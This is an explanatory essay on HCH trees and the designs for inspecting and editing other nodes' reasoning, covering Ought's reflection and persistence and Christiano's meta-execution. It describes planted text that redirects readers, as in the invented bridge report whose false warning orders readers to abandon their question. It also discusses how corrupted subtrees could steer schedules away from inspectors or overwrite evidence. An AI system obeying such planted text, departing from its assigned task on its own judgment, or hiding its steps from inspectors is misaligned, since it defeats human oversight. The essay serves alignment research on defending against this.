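# Inspecting and editing the reasoning of other nodes in trees of humans consulting copies of themselves

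## The consultation tree and what a parent cannot see

HCH is an idealised procedure in which a person answers a hard question with the help of copies of herself. She gives each part of the question she cannot settle alone to a copy, who can divide that part and consult further copies. The acronym stands for "Humans consulting HCH" and, like the procedure, contains itself. Nobody has built HCH. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people want, use it as a target that a trained system might approximate, and as a way to ask whether a very large organisation of well-meaning people would deserve trust.

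In the basic version, each person sees only the answers from the copies she consulted, not how they reached them. Several researchers have therefore proposed letting some members of the tree read, and in some designs edit, the reasoning of others. Whether this makes the final answer more trustworthy depends on what can go wrong in the tree, which in turn depends on how the tree works.

The idea comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. His *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), first posted in January 2016, describes a human, Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano thought this was the best way then available to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", roughly what a person would conclude if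 she could follow up every line of thought she considers relevant, though he said it had plenty of problems. The definition doesn't specify how to think well, so the quality of the answers depends on how Hugh uses the machine.

### How a tree reaches an answer

In a comment on Christiano's post, Richard Kennaway asked how the process ever stops. If the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, the perfect imitation of Hugh will ask the machine too, and so will the imitation inside that one. Another commenter, Vaniver, conceded that many strategies never stop. For example, if Hugh passes the question on unchanged, every copy does the same and none of them works on it. But the process should finish if Hugh answers whatever he can and divides only the questions that are too complicated for him. Kennaway added that this requires the pieces to be smaller than the original question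 in some well-defined sense.

In Vaniver's example, Hugh does not know how to prove a mathematical conjecture, but he could prove it if he had three smaller results, A, B and C. He asks a separate copy of himself for each. The copy who receives A cannot prove it directly either, so he asks for Aa, Ab and Ac. The copy who receives Aa sees the proof at once and writes it out. That proof goes back to the Hugh working on A, who combines it with whatever came back on Ab and Ac (a proof, a disproof, or an admission of failure) and writes his own conclusion. The Hugh at the top does the same with A, B and C.

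Each human handling one piece of work is a node. A node is the parent of the nodes it asks, and they are its children. A node and everyone it consults, directly or indirectly, form a subtree. Parents send questions to their children and receive answers. Separate branches don't communicate with each other, so they may prove the same lemma thousands of times without anyone noticing.

The commenter cousin_it proposed a tree with ten levels, in which each person thinks for one day and can make ten queries. If every node uses all its queries, the tree contains 1,111,111,111 days of work, or about three million years. Christiano guessed that such a tree could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least if nodes could also pass one another pointers, which are references to data or to an agent that a node can hand on without inspecting what they refer to. He said that most people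 were less optimistic, and cousin_it replied that one day is not enough to become fluent even in calculus. Whoever is right, no one in such a tree could follow the whole argument that she is helping to make.

cousin_it also raised a stranger possibility. The definition requires only that the machine's answers match what Hugh would say if he had that machine, and more than one machine might meet the requirement. One of them might return a "universal answer" that brainwashes Hugh into returning the same universal answer. Christiano agreed that where the chain of queries has no bottom, the definition leaves a class of solutions, and that somebody would have to do the work of ruling out a bad one. A tree with a fixed number of levels escapes this puzzle, because the lowest nodes have nobody to consult: their answers come first, and the rest follow from them. It does not escape the behaviour in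 cousin_it's example, in which a reader passes something on because of what reading it did to him.

Christiano later described a more powerful version, strong HCH. In plain HCH, a copy disappears once it has replied, but in strong HCH a node can return to an agent it consulted before, and messages can include pointers to agents and data. A parent who doubts an answer can go back and ask how the agent arrived at it. This helps, though she gets only the agent's own account of its work. Repeated consultation also lets parents favour agents whose replies they liked, for whatever reason. It may undermine the division of labour too, since a parent with access to one capable agent might keep questioning that agent and never split the problem.

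HCH is the ideal limit of a training scheme called iterated amplification. Researchers first collect a human's answers to many questions and train a model to imitate her. Next they give her copies of that model as assistants, so that she can answer harder questions by delegating parts of them, and they train a new model to imitate the human together with her assistants. Then they repeat the step with the new model. If f₀ is the function from questions to answers that the human computes alone, and fₙ is the one she computes when she can consult fₙ₋₁, then each round adds a level to the tree, and HCH is the limit of fₙ as n grows. Safety then depends on whether HCH would give trustworthy answers and whether training would produce something that behaves like HCH. A model that has learned to imitate a whole subtree can answer at once. The lower levels then no longer run as separate steps, so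 they don't leave the notes that someone could read in HCH.

### What reaches the parent

Part of the case for trusting HCH has always been that its members communicate in ordinary language, so somebody could monitor them, though in the plain version nobody does. Looking at the written records helps show exactly what a parent misses.

The research organisation Ought studied how to divide reasoning into small pieces. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by Ought, represents a node's work as a table called the workspace, which contains the question, a body holding the sub-questions asked so far, and eventually the reply. The sample task is to multiply 351 by 5019. The example shows one of many ways to divide this task, in which Hugh sends out two sub-questions and one of the copies sends out a third.

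| Node | Question | Sub-questions and answers received | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 351 × 5019? | 351 × 5000? 1,755,000. 351 × 19? 6,669. | 1,761,669 |
| First child | 351 × 5000? | None | 1,755,000 |
| Second child | 351 × 19? | 351 × 20? 7,020. | 6,669 |
| Grandchild | 351 × 20? | None | 7,020 |

A row of this table, together with any notes the node made on the way, is that node's transcript. In an answer-only tree, the Hugh at the top sees only the top row. He knows that a copy answered 6,669, but not that the copy subtracted 351 from 7,020 to get it, or that there was a grandchild.

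If the grandchild slips and replies 7,200, the second child correctly subtracts 351 and replies 6,849, and the top node correctly adds and announces 1,761,849. The result is wrong even though two of the three people on that path made no mistake. The top node has few ways to find this out. He can do the multiplication himself, which defeats the purpose of delegating it. He can ask the same question again, but a perfect imitation of the same person, given the same words, has no reason to answer differently. His best option is to get the number another way, say by asking for 350 × 19 and adding 19. Such cross-checks take little work in arithmetic, but for a question about which of two research programmes is more promising, it is much less clear what the other way would be.

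If he could read the second child's transcript, he would quickly see that 7,200 cannot be right, since twice 351 is 702. He would still not know how the mistake arose, because the child merely received that figure. The explanation is in the grandchild's transcript, one level further down, and in a deeper tree it could be many levels further down. Once the figure is corrected, the child's subtraction and the top node's sum must also be redone, because both depended on it. An edit is a change of this kind to another node's transcript, after which the results that depend on it must be recomputed.

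A transcript records only what a node wrote, and people do not write down everything that influences them. Hugh may read an argument that frightens him, make no note of it, and then lean towards one conclusion for the rest of the day while citing good reasons, perhaps without knowing he is doing it. An inspector, a node whose task is to examine another node's transcript, can tell from it whether the written steps support the reply, but not whether they are why the node gave that reply.

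### How well-meaning nodes go wrong

A tree of honest people may not be an honest tree, because a person with good intentions might not do the assigned task. Suppose a node receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and has somehow become certain that replying "42" will save the world, while any other reply will doom it. A caring person would write "42". This case is absurd, but milder ones are easy to imagine, such as a node deciding that its parent is asking the wrong question and answering one it considers more important. The node may even be right to do this, but a parent who receives only the answer can't tell whether it was.

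John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, gave an example in which this sort of departure spreads. An agent far down the tree ignores its original task and returns a message that the person at the top "urgently needs to know" something, followed by an argument. Its parent finds the argument compelling and includes it in its own reply, because withholding it would be irresponsible if it were true. The grandparent then faces the same choice, with slightly more reason to pass the message on, because a copy of herself has evidently read it and taken it seriously. Everyone along the way is honest and only trying to help. In this process, called memetic corruption, how far a message rises depends on how well it gets readers to pass it on, which may have little to do with whether it is true.

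One such message might do little harm, but Wentworth was concerned about how many there would be. An enormous tree will produce many stray messages, and where several reach the same reader on the way up, that reader will have to choose which ones to forward. The message that reaches the top will then have been selected, from a very large number, for how likely readers were to forward it.

Some invented figures show how strongly forwarding can favour gripping messages over dull ones. In the ten-level tree, with its billion nodes on the lowest level, eight nodes in a row must forward a message from the bottom before the person at the top reads it. If each node forwards a dull stray message one time in ten, the message reaches the top with probability 0.1⁸, or one in a hundred million. If each forwards a gripping message nine times in ten, the probability is 0.9⁸, about 43 per cent. The ninefold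 advantage at each step multiplies to about 43 million over all eight. Gripping messages would therefore outnumber dull ones at the top even if they were a million times rarer at the bottom.

The calculation assumes that the eight readers are independent, but copies of one person are not. If an argument persuades Hugh on level nine, it will probably persuade him on level eight. If he is the kind of person who says "I asked for a lemma" and throws the message away, he will probably do that on every level. So the danger depends on one person's weaknesses, which are repeated throughout the tree. A staff of different people might include someone the message wouldn't persuade.

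Wei Dai, who is himself sceptical of HCH, pressed Wentworth on the comparison with large organisations. Economists trace much of the inefficiency of firms and markets to participants wanting different things, and copies of one person presumably want the same thing. HCH also has unlimited free labour, so it is not obvious why it would share the failures of human bureaucracies. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about twenty people who were broadly on the same side, and they had plenty of coordination problems. He also pointed out that people hide evidence against their own answers by reflex, without any selfish plan. Copies would share the reflex, and claims that have lost the contrary evidence should travel further up the tree. This seems a good reply as far as it goes, because selection among messages requires only that readers respond to some messages more than others,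 even if nobody's interests conflict. It leaves open how strong the effect would be, which nobody has measured in anything resembling HCH.

Wentworth was unsure whether copies of him would cope with memetic selection. He thought they probably would, since they would be watching for it, but he distrusted this conclusion because most people would say the same of themselves and most of them would be wrong. Experiments would also help, because a node that can test a claim has a reason to drop it that doesn't depend on how the claim makes anyone feel. The arithmetic tree has such tests everywhere, but a tree working on philosophy has very few.

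In Wentworth's answer-only tree, a node five levels above the origin of an urgent claim sees the claim and a copy of herself vouching for it. With the transcripts, she could trace the claim to a single node that had been asked for something else, and see that the copies in between had added no evidence. She would also have the full original argument, in the form that persuaded everyone below her.

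### Where corruption starts

Selection explains how a bad message rises but not where it came from, which matters a good deal to an inspector.

Harmful text can enter the tree from outside, either in the question put to the top node or in a document that a node consults. A competitor with powerful search tools might look for a message that seems innocent but sends part of the tree off course once the nodes begin to work on it. Political and religious writings have led people to abandon their earlier aims and recruit others to new ones, so text with this power exists, though the known examples tend to be long. A strict limit on message length would keep out a manifesto, but a 280-character opening could still do harm if it made the reader ask a question whose answer continues the argument.

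Manipulation can also arise from a deliberate search inside the tree. Suppose a node runs a powerful automated theorem prover to check his assumptions for unforeseen consequences. The prover returns a valid proof that unless he acts in a certain way, somebody will simulate many copies of him and torture them. He can find no flaw in it. Nobody has ever met a convincing argument of this kind, and none may exist. But people have considered only a small fraction of the possible arguments, and a program that searches without regard to what people normally think about could go well beyond those. If the frightened node shapes his answers to steer his parents, his part of the tree has become a malign subcomputation, meaning that its output serves an aim other than answering the question honestly.

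An honest inspector can look for evidence of such a search, because it would normally appear in the notes. A rule against open-ended searches would prevent some of these cases, but the tree would lose whatever those searches might have found. Christiano recognized this general trade-off from the start. A more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect her interests.

The remaining source can arise without an adversary or exotic software. Charlie Steiner, treating HCH as a dynamical system, argued that its most likely failures resemble attractors, which are states that a system returns to after a small disturbance. For a person answering messages, an attractor is a set of texts such that reading one leads her to write another from the same set. Steiner's toy example is very sad text, which makes its reader write something very sad. Such patterns last because, when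 a message drifts slightly from the pattern, the next reader's ordinary inclinations lead her to write something closer to it. A sequence of flashing lights that hypnotised its viewer into reproducing it would be a poor attractor, since a slightly garbled copy would presumably have no effect.

The durable patterns should therefore look like exaggerated versions of normal human behaviour. Steiner's candidates include a way of framing the problem that each reader adopts because the last one did, an apparent solution to everything, a joke too good to keep to oneself and a seductive conspiracy theory. Adversarial inputs, he wrote, are almost impossible to eradicate but will probably not turn up unless a powerful adversary is searching for them. Attractors are more likely to vanish when someone changes the set-up, but they can arise without an adversary, and he did not expect training to remove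 them easily. A shared framing also leaves no suspicious step to find. Every transcript in the subtree may read like competent work, and an inspector who is another copy of the same person is liable to find the framing as natural as the copies who used it did.

The transcript an inspector reads may therefore contain a foreign text, a search that somebody should not have run, or nothing that looks out of place. Does reading or rewriting other nodes' transcripts stop the corruption in each of these cases?

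## Ought's designs for inspecting and revising a tree of workspaces

Ought's taxonomy, which uses the workspace tables, includes mechanisms for both reading and rewriting. Reflection lets a node examine the tree it belongs to, while edits and persistence let people revise work that would otherwise be final. In a progress report, Ought (2018) dated the taxonomy to March 2018. The taxonomy is unsigned, but its first-person remarks are probably Andreas Stuhlmüller's. In *Ought*, a short entry on the organisation, Pace credits him with a general presentation of the project.

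Ought describes the page as mostly a review of Christiano's work. It also drew on its own dialog markets, a scheme for rewarding contributors to a shared line of reasoning, and added "a few new bits here and there" without marking them. It credits Christiano with follow-up questions to agents and with meta-execution, but names no source for reflection, edits or persistence. However, Christiano's program *alba*, whose budget system Ought adopted, also has a "reflect" command, though it returns a pointer to the agent that gave the command and doesn't lay out the whole tree. *Dwimmer*, another of his small programs, lets a node delete items from its own working environment. The part most likely to be original is persistence, together with the rules for passing a change on to the rest of the tree.

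### Reading the tree

When a person in a large tree gives the command "reflect", the system turns the whole tree of workspaces into a data structure and returns a pointer to it. She can't read the whole structure herself, because she has only fifteen minutes and it may record the work of thousands of people. She sends a copy of herself a new question containing the pointer, and the copy can open a small part of the structure and delegate the rest.

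Ought's sample questions include how the parts of the tree used their budgets, which limit how many further calls a node can make, and whether any part explicitly searched through more than a million possibilities. The second question could have exposed the theorem prover in the earlier example before anyone had to read the frightening proof it found.

A search of this kind is fairly easy to look for. A copy opens one workspace, notes the largest search in it and asks the same question about each child. If s(v) is the size of the largest search in workspace v, and c₁ to cₖ are its children, the largest search in the subtree is

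M(v) = max(s(v), M(c₁), …, M(cₖ)).

Each reader compares a few numbers, and nobody needs to understand what the tree is working on. But the rule misses a search of two million possibilities if it is spread over two thousand nodes that each try a thousand, because no single workspace contains a large search. To catch it, the readers must know which small searches belong together and add up the possibilities they tried.

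Ought proposed reflection for failures of this sort, in which every step looks reasonable given what each person can see, but the final answer is wrong. Suppose a node wants to know whether a drug works. It asks three children to look for evidence in medical reviews, a news archive and an expert's summary. Each child reports one good study that favours the drug by three to one. The parent starts from even odds, treats the studies as independent and arrives at 27 to 1, or 96 per cent. But all three children found the same trial, so the odds should be only 3 to 1, or 75 per cent.

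An inspector could approve each child's transcript and still miss the error. Asking which documents more than one branch relied on would reveal it, but someone has to think to ask. A copy who shares one of the framings that worried Steiner has no particular reason to ask where that framing came from.

The data structure can also include the workspaces above the node that gave the command. In Ought's example, a node doesn't know which unit its answer should be in. It gives a copy access to the work above instead of asking its parent, and the copy replies that square metres would be most useful. Ought expected this to replace some communication if what people had written down mattered more than what they had in mind.

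More importantly, seeing a node's ancestors shows an inspector what the node's answer is for, while the work below shows how the node reached it. A request to list the weak points of a town's water supply looks the same whether the top node wants to protect the supply or poison it, and the person who receives the request can find out which only by looking at the nodes above.

This access creates a new way for nodes to be corrupted. In an answer-only tree, a manipulative passage in the top question reaches a node five levels down only if the people in between copy it into their own questions. A node that can read its ancestors may read the whole passage directly. It may also see which conclusion the top node favours and bias its answer towards that conclusion.

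Ought's *Patchwork*, a command-line program written after the taxonomy, implements parts of this design. Each answer comes with a pointer to the workspace that produced it, so a parent who doubts an answer can open the child's workspace, then the grandchild's, and trace a claim down the tree. But the program doesn't keep a recoverable record of which pointers a node opened. If a child receives a pointer to a long report and replies that the report contains nothing alarming, an inspector can't tell whether the child opened it. She also can't tell who read an infected document, which is one of the main things she would want to know. Ought called Patchwork's approach a weak form of reflection and thought a complete form would probably have to store the history of what each node saw.

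In *Factored Cognition with Reflection*, rmoehn (2019), a programmer outside Ought, announced Jursey, a similar program in which a node can also look at earlier states of the tree. The accompanying notes, *So what?*, estimate that this ability, called reflection, takes less than a person-month to implement, and report that the basic but complete version works badly with automation. Patchwork, for instance, saves a person's response to a workspace and reuses it when an identical workspace appears. A workspace that includes its own history will seldom have an exact duplicate, which may be part of the problem. The notes call fixing this "much work for an insignificant feature". That may be fair for a small experimental program, but a very large tree that can't reuse responses needs a person for almost every step.

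### Rewriting it

Reflection lets a person find a faulty workspace but not change it. In the simpler designs a workspace is append-only, so a person can add sub-questions and answers but can't alter what is already there. Edits remove that restriction. In Ought's example, the question is how many US dimes would fill a bathtub. Slot A of the workspace contains the volume of a dime, 0.34 cubic centimetres, and slot B contains five ways to approach the problem. The next person tries all five and puts the results in slot A, which erases the volume.

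Edits are attractive because they make each person's job smaller. An editor only has to improve the workspace a little. Someone who takes on a whole question has to divide it well, judge the answers and make clear how far others can rely on her reply, and a mistake in any of these can spoil the final answer.

Even if people can edit a workspace, they have to do so before somebody submits a reply, because the reply closes it. A persistent workspace stays open after a reply. It can start with the reply "I don't know", and the system can show it to one person after another, each of whom makes a small improvement or passes.

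If replies can change after other people have used them, the system has to track who used each one. Ought's design marks a workspace as stale when something it depends on has changed, so that someone will review it. When an editor changes a reply, the system updates the parent's workspace and marks it stale. When she changes the wording of a sub-question, the system marks the child workspace that was answering the old wording. One edit can therefore mark workspaces both above and below it in the tree. A spreadsheet tracks dependencies in a similar way, but it recalculates the affected cells automatically. In Ought's tree, a person must open each stale workspace and decide what the change means there. If she leaves the reply as it was, the system does not mark the parent.

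Ought's companion page, *Networks of Workspaces*, proposes a practical system, with edits and persistence planned for the first stage of development, and reflection for the third. The system leaves out the follow-up questions of strong HCH, partly because edits can serve a similar purpose and partly because a change early in a conversation would require someone to update everything after it.

### A correction travels to the root

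The following example is invented, and so is its combination of reflection and persistence. Ought presented reflection as a way to read a tree and persistence as a way to improve workspaces one at a time. Its description doesn't clearly let an inspector find a distant workspace through reflection and immediately rewrite it.

A town wants to know whether repairing its bridge would be cheaper over thirty years than replacing it. The top node learns from one child that a new bridge costs £5 million and asks another about repair. The child working on repair knows that the initial work costs £2 million and asks a copy about later resurfacing. That copy knows that each resurfacing costs £400,000, but not how often the bridge will need one. It sends a fourth-level node an engineer's report and asks how long a new surface lasts.

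Somebody has added a false sentence to the report, saying that the bridge will collapse within a year and that any reader must warn the people in charge. The fourth-level node is alarmed, ignores the question about the surface and passes on the warning. Each node above it does the same.

| Level | Question | Reply before the edit | Reply after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it cheaper to repair or replace the bridge? | Replace it now, because it will collapse within a year. | Repair it, for £2.8 million against £5 million. |
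| 2 | What will repair cost over thirty years? | Do not repair it. It will collapse within a year. | £2.8 million |
| 3 | What will later resurfacing cost? | Warn the people in charge that it will collapse within a year. | £800,000 |
| 4 | How long does a new surface last? | Urgent: the bridge will collapse within a year. | Ten years |

The system later shows the top workspace to another copy, who notices that a question about cost was answered with a warning. She gives the reflect command and asks an inspector to find where the warning came from and what supports it. The inspector opens the second-level workspace and finds that its author took the warning from level three without adding evidence. The third-level author took it from level four. No child of the level-four workspace supplied the warning, so the inspector opens the report. It has a table that gives the life of a surface as ten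 years, and it states the warning without any measurements to support it.

She changes the fourth-level reply to "Ten years", and the system marks level three as stale. The person who opens that workspace works out that the bridge will need new surfaces after ten and twenty years, at a total cost of £800,000. The system then marks level two, where someone adds the initial £2 million and writes £2.8 million. Finally, it marks the top workspace, where someone compares the two prices and recommends repair. The correction takes one edit and three revisions, and nobody has to reopen the branch on the price of a new bridge.

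The correction could easily have stopped halfway. The person who opens level three sees "Ten years", the old reply and any notes her frightened predecessor left. She may decide that a warning of collapse matters more than a resurfacing bill and keep the warning. Her reply then stays the same, the system doesn't mark level two, and the top node still tells the town to replace the bridge. If each of the three people has an even chance of dropping the warning, the correction reaches the top only one time in eight. The system could avoid this by giving each person a blank workspace with only the question and the corrected answers, but that would lose any good work in the old one.

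Ought's practical system would save what a person did in one workspace and repeat it wherever an identical workspace appears. If another part of the tree has asked the same question about the same report, the false warning appears there too. The inspector's edit doesn't correct that copy unless the system also withdraws the saved response and marks every workspace that used it.

The inspector may also be wrong. If the bridge is about to fall down, she has deleted the most important sentence in the tree, and nobody above her will know. It would be safer to restore the answer about the surface and send the warning to a separate node as a question about the bridge's condition. That node would try to check the warning before it reached the top node.

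### When inspection needs a tree of its own

The bridge inspector could follow one claim through four transcripts, but inspectors in a very large tree would see as little of the whole as the people they were inspecting. Ought recognised that this might create a bootstrapping problem. A system that can reason about large computations could repair whatever stops small pieces of thinking from solving complex problems. But the system would have to build that ability from small pieces of thinking, which may not work until the repairs are in place, and a tree that could already reason well about large computations might not need the repairs.

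Ought's companion page frames the worry as a comparison between how large a computation can grow before it needs reflection and how large a computation must be to carry out reflection. If the second size is larger, "we are in trouble". Suppose that trees become unreliable above 1,000 workspaces. If a tree of 200 can inspect them, the inspecting tree is well within the safe range. If inspection takes 5,000, the inspecting tree is five times that limit, and adding another tree to inspect it doesn't obviously help.

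Neither number is known, and the size inspection requires probably depends on what the inspector is looking for. An inspector tracing one explicit claim follows a single path and opens about as many transcripts as the tree has levels. Finding the largest search requires readers to visit the whole tree, but each reader's task is easy. Judging whether a long philosophical argument holds together may require somebody to understand most of it, and the bootstrapping worry seems strongest there. So reflection could work well against stray messages long before it could deal with subtle errors of reasoning.

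Ought's first experiments suggest how much harder reading becomes when people divide it up. In December, Ought (2018) reported on seven one-hour sessions with Mosaic, its web application for trees of questions. Between seven and ten people took part in each session, and in all but one they worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, roughly twelve times as long. Ought thought the participants could learn to solve such questions reliably, but hesitated to draw conclusions about whether the approach would work in general. An inspector has to do similar reading, and her text may be much longer than an exam passage.

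### Choosing what to revise, and remembering what changed

In an ordinary tree, it is clear which workspace needs work next. If every workspace stays open, someone could work on any of them, and the person doing the work can't choose because she sees only one at a time. Ought suggested that cycling through all the workspaces might be enough to reach good answers eventually, but expected the order to greatly affect efficiency.

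In the bridge example, the order in which the system visits workspaces determines how many rounds the inspector's edit takes to improve the top level. If the system visits every workspace from the top down, it reaches the top two levels before level three has changed, so only level three improves in the first round. Level two improves in the second round and the top level in the third. If the system works from the bottom up, all three levels improve in one round. In a ten-level tree, a correction at the bottom would take nine rounds to reach the top if the system worked from the top down, and one if it worked from the bottom up.

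Revisiting the workspaces forever doesn't guarantee that the tree settles, either. Hugh might edit a workspace to make it more cautious, then see the cautious version and make it bolder again. If he always responds to the same text in the same way, he will alternate between the two versions for as long as the system keeps asking him, even though each edit looks like an improvement to him.

Ought at first expected human managers to assign the work in its experiments. This turned out to be harder than it had thought, so Ought gave Mosaic an automatic scheduler, which made sure that people resolved sub-questions before their parents and that two people didn't work on the same workspace at once. Ought thought the natural long-run approach was to let the question-answering system decide which workspace to show to whom. Those decisions would then benefit from everything the tree can work out, but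 corruption in the tree could also affect them. A subtree that can influence the schedule can keep inspectors away from its own workspaces. A message designed to seem urgent might have a similar effect by drawing everyone's attention elsewhere.

Edits also destroy evidence. After the bridge correction, the fourth-level workspace contains "Ten years" and no sign of the earlier error. If the same warning turns up in another branch a week later, an inspector can't compare the two cases. A node that wants to hide a bad step can overwrite it. Ought noticed a milder version of this problem, which is that a person who works continuously remembers how her notes developed, while each editor in a series sees only the current version. Ought thought this might not matter if every person made one small change and left, but an inspector looking for the source of a message needs the earlier versions.

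Keeping old versions is technically simple. Jursey uses a database that stores an unchangeable snapshot of each past state, and *So what?* describes this as a clear advantage. Patchwork doesn't allow edits to existing workspaces. A person who regrets a question asks a new one and attaches the earlier computation, so that others can reuse the parts that still hold. Ought thought this would need more work to become as convenient as editing, and was prepared to reconsider real edits if it couldn't make this approach work. However, when old versions are kept, a manipulative message that an inspector has removed from the current version can still influence anyone who reads the history.

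### Who holds the pen

The bridge example depends on a healthy inspector, but the taxonomy has no separate class of inspectors, and anyone who receives a workspace can edit it. Ought knew that making more human calls raises the chance that one of them will fail. It thought that repeated improvement might make the tree more reliable, but left open how the two effects were related.

A simple model gives part of the answer. Suppose that on each visit to a workspace, there is a probability e that the editor corrupts it. Otherwise she is healthy, and if the workspace is already corrupt she repairs it with probability r. After many visits, the chance that the workspace is corrupt settles at

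x = e / (e + (1 − e)r).

If one editor in a hundred is corrupt and healthy editors repair half of the bad workspaces they see, x is about 2 per cent. If they repair only one in twenty, x is about 17 per cent. Even if they repair every one, x never falls below e, because the last editor may have been corrupt. If the first author is as likely to corrupt a workspace as later editors are, endless revision leaves the tree no better than a single attempt, and usually worse.

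So revision helps against corruption only if editors are less likely to introduce it than authors were. If authors corrupt one workspace in ten and editors repair half, revision reduces corruption from 10 per cent to about 2. The model leaves out ordinary mistakes, which a fresh reader often catches, and it treats every visit as independent. With copies of one person, both e and r could be much worse for the messages that best persuade her.

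Ought observed people passing flawed work to one another in a shared workspace, though in a sequence rather than a tree. In its Relay experiments, participants took ten-minute turns on a mathematical or programming puzzle and left their notes for the next person. They made 281 attempts on 40 problems and solved four of the problems. Participants found it hard to be confident that the strangers before them hadn't introduced a bug, and sometimes one had. Ought couldn't tell how much of the failure came from splitting up the work, because some participants could not have solved the puzzles alone either. Tests for the correctness of each part seemed to help, probably because they let a newcomer check the work without trusting whoever did it.

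These participants were trying to help and could change only the workspace in front of them. Someone who can edit distant workspaces can do much more damage. A corrupt editor with access to the top workspace can write a message there directly, without anyone forwarding it. In its discussion of pointers, Ought warned that if changes can affect distant parts of the tree without passing through the parent, it becomes less clear what a node should be trying to do. This concern is related to Christiano's case against changing data in place. Persistence avoids some of this danger when the system assigns one workspace at a time and sends changes along the links between parents and children. The inspector in the bridge example is not bound by that restriction.

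The system could take the power away again by letting inspectors only recommend edits, which a separate person would have to approve. Ought also proposed occasional in-depth evaluations of individual contributions to decide what reward each deserved. Rewards might discourage a paid worker from being careless, but they would do little to stop someone who sincerely believes that a bridge is about to collapse. Requiring a second person's approval would do more to stop her, unless that person is a copy who finds the same argument convincing.

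The inspector has more reason to find the warning convincing than the nodes above level four, which saw short summaries of it. She followed it to its source and read the original passage, which had already persuaded a copy of her to abandon the question. If it persuades her too, she can act on it by rewriting the tree.

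## Christiano's meta-execution, where no node reads the whole

In 2016 Christiano proposed meta-execution, in which copies of an agent process a text together although none of them sees much of it. The copy who decides whether an argument holds may never see the author's wording, so a persuasive passage is less likely to win that copy over.

### How a tree of messages becomes an action

A message in meta-execution is a piece of text that can contain pointers to other messages or to agents. For example, someone who reads the message "The list with first element [green] and remaining elements [purple]" learns that there is a list, but not what is on it. The referenced messages can contain pointers too, so one line can represent an object of any size.

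Suppose an agent has some state, meaning everything it remembers, and receives an input, perhaps a long document. The system gives a copy of the agent only a message asking what an agent in state [red] should do after receiving input [blue], where [red] and [blue] are pointers to the state and the document. The copy can open a pointer, create a fresh agent, send a message to an agent and see the answer, or write a reply, which ends its part of the work. Its messages can include pointers it has never opened. For example, it can ask for the smallest element of [purple] according to [blue] without knowing what the elements are or what "smallest" means in this case.

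Each reply goes to whoever asked the question, and the first agent's reply determines what the whole system does. But that reply may be full of pointers, and the system needs a plain string of characters to act on, so it asks for the first character and then for the rest. If it can't use the answer directly, it asks for the character's ASCII code, which is the number a computer stores for it, and then whether that number is zero and whether it is even or odd. A capital A has the code 65, which is odd, so the next questions would presumably be about 32, and so on down to zero. Any output can be reduced to yes-or-no questions in this way. Once the system has its output, it asks what state the agent should end up in and keeps the answer, which is also a message, as the agent's new memory.

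Christiano described the design as strong HCH, plus a style of programming in which plain-language descriptions accompany the steps, plus a level of indirection. The indirection means that the system starts by asking what an agent should do with a question instead of asking the question itself. Liam Donovan wondered whether the indirection mainly makes the system more secure and the other parts mainly make it more capable. That seems about half right, because the indirection keeps even the top node from reading the original question, but the pointers that hide the parts of a document come with strong HCH.

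### A frightening paragraph in four pieces

Suppose the false warning in the engineer's report on the bridge is now a whole paragraph. Its author claims that the east pier has moved eleven centimetres since March. He adds that any pier that moves more than ten centimetres in a year will collapse within the next year. He then accuses officials of burying every earlier report, and ends by ordering the reader to drop her question and warn the people in charge. Someone who reads the whole paragraph gets a reason to be afraid, a reason to distrust the usual channels and something to do about it.

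In this invented example, a node receives the question "How long does a new surface last, according to [report]?" One copy finds the table that gives ten years. Another checks whether anything else in the report matters to the answer and comes to "the paragraph with sentences [a], [b], [c] and [d]". She sends each sentence, unopened, to a separate reader and then asks three more copies about the results.

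| Reader | What she sees | What she replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sentence [a] | A claim that [object] has moved by [amount] |
| 2 | Sentence [b] | A claim that any [object] that moves by more than [limit] will fail within a year |
| 3 | Sentence [c] | An accusation against [group], without evidence |
| 4 | Sentence [d] | An order to the reader to do [action] |
| 5 | The first two replies, and the question whether [object] will fail within a year | Yes, if both claims are true and [amount] exceeds [limit] |
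| 6 | The question whether any measurement in [report] supports either claim | No |
| 7 | The question whether [action], a warning, would answer a question about a length of time | No |

The copy who sent out the pieces now knows that the paragraph contains a valid argument from two unsupported claims, an accusation, and an irrelevant order. She replies that the surface lasts ten years and that somebody should separately check a claim about the condition of [object]. If the pier is moving, that check could still reveal it.

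Reader 4 sees an order from a stranger without the facts that made it seem urgent, and reader 5 sees a syllogism that doesn't mention a bridge. This protection depends on how the readers behave. The four operations don't stop a curious node from opening [a], [b], [c] and [d] in turn and so reading the whole paragraph. The replies also have to be dull, because if reader 1 writes that the pier is about to give way and people will die, the next node will be just as alarmed. Christiano therefore expected each copy to try not to create anything that later copies couldn't handle safely. An attacker would have to overcome that effort as well as write a persuasive paragraph.

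If a single sentence is still dangerous, the readers can divide it further. Each word can go to a copy who answers questions about it, and other copies can build up the sentence's meaning from those answers. Christiano wanted to work in stages rather than process every long message word by word from the start. A first round might divide a thousand words into sentences and train a model on the result, and a later round could use that model and divide the sentences.

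### Making harmful inputs harder to find

The aim is what Christiano called security amplification, which means using copies of an agent to build a system that is harder to attack than the agent itself. He measured security by how hard it is to find an input that makes the agent behave badly, not by how common such inputs are. If finding one is exponentially difficult, nobody will encounter one in practice.

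Christiano wanted each round to multiply the difficulty. If each round doubles an attacker's search time, thirty rounds make the search about a billion times as long, whereas if each round just adds the original search time, they make it 31 times as long.

He tried the idea on three imaginary weaknesses. The simplest is an agent that goes wrong whenever it reads, or even thinks of, the phrase "not playing solitaire". It doesn't know this, so it can't watch for the phrase. Under meta-execution, no copy has to see those three words together. An attacker would instead have to create a situation that leads a copy to write the phrase herself, and the copies can make that harder by varying their wording at random.

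An argument that is more convincing than it should be is a worse problem, since someone eventually has to decide whether [x] follows from [a] and [b]. Christiano suggested checking whether the agent still accepts the conclusion when she sees only an outline of how she reached it. If one step in the outline was faulty, another round can divide that step. But she might be convinced by an argument, by its outline, and by an outline of how she judged that outline. He called this a fixed point. However many rounds are added, attacking the system is no harder than finding such an argument.

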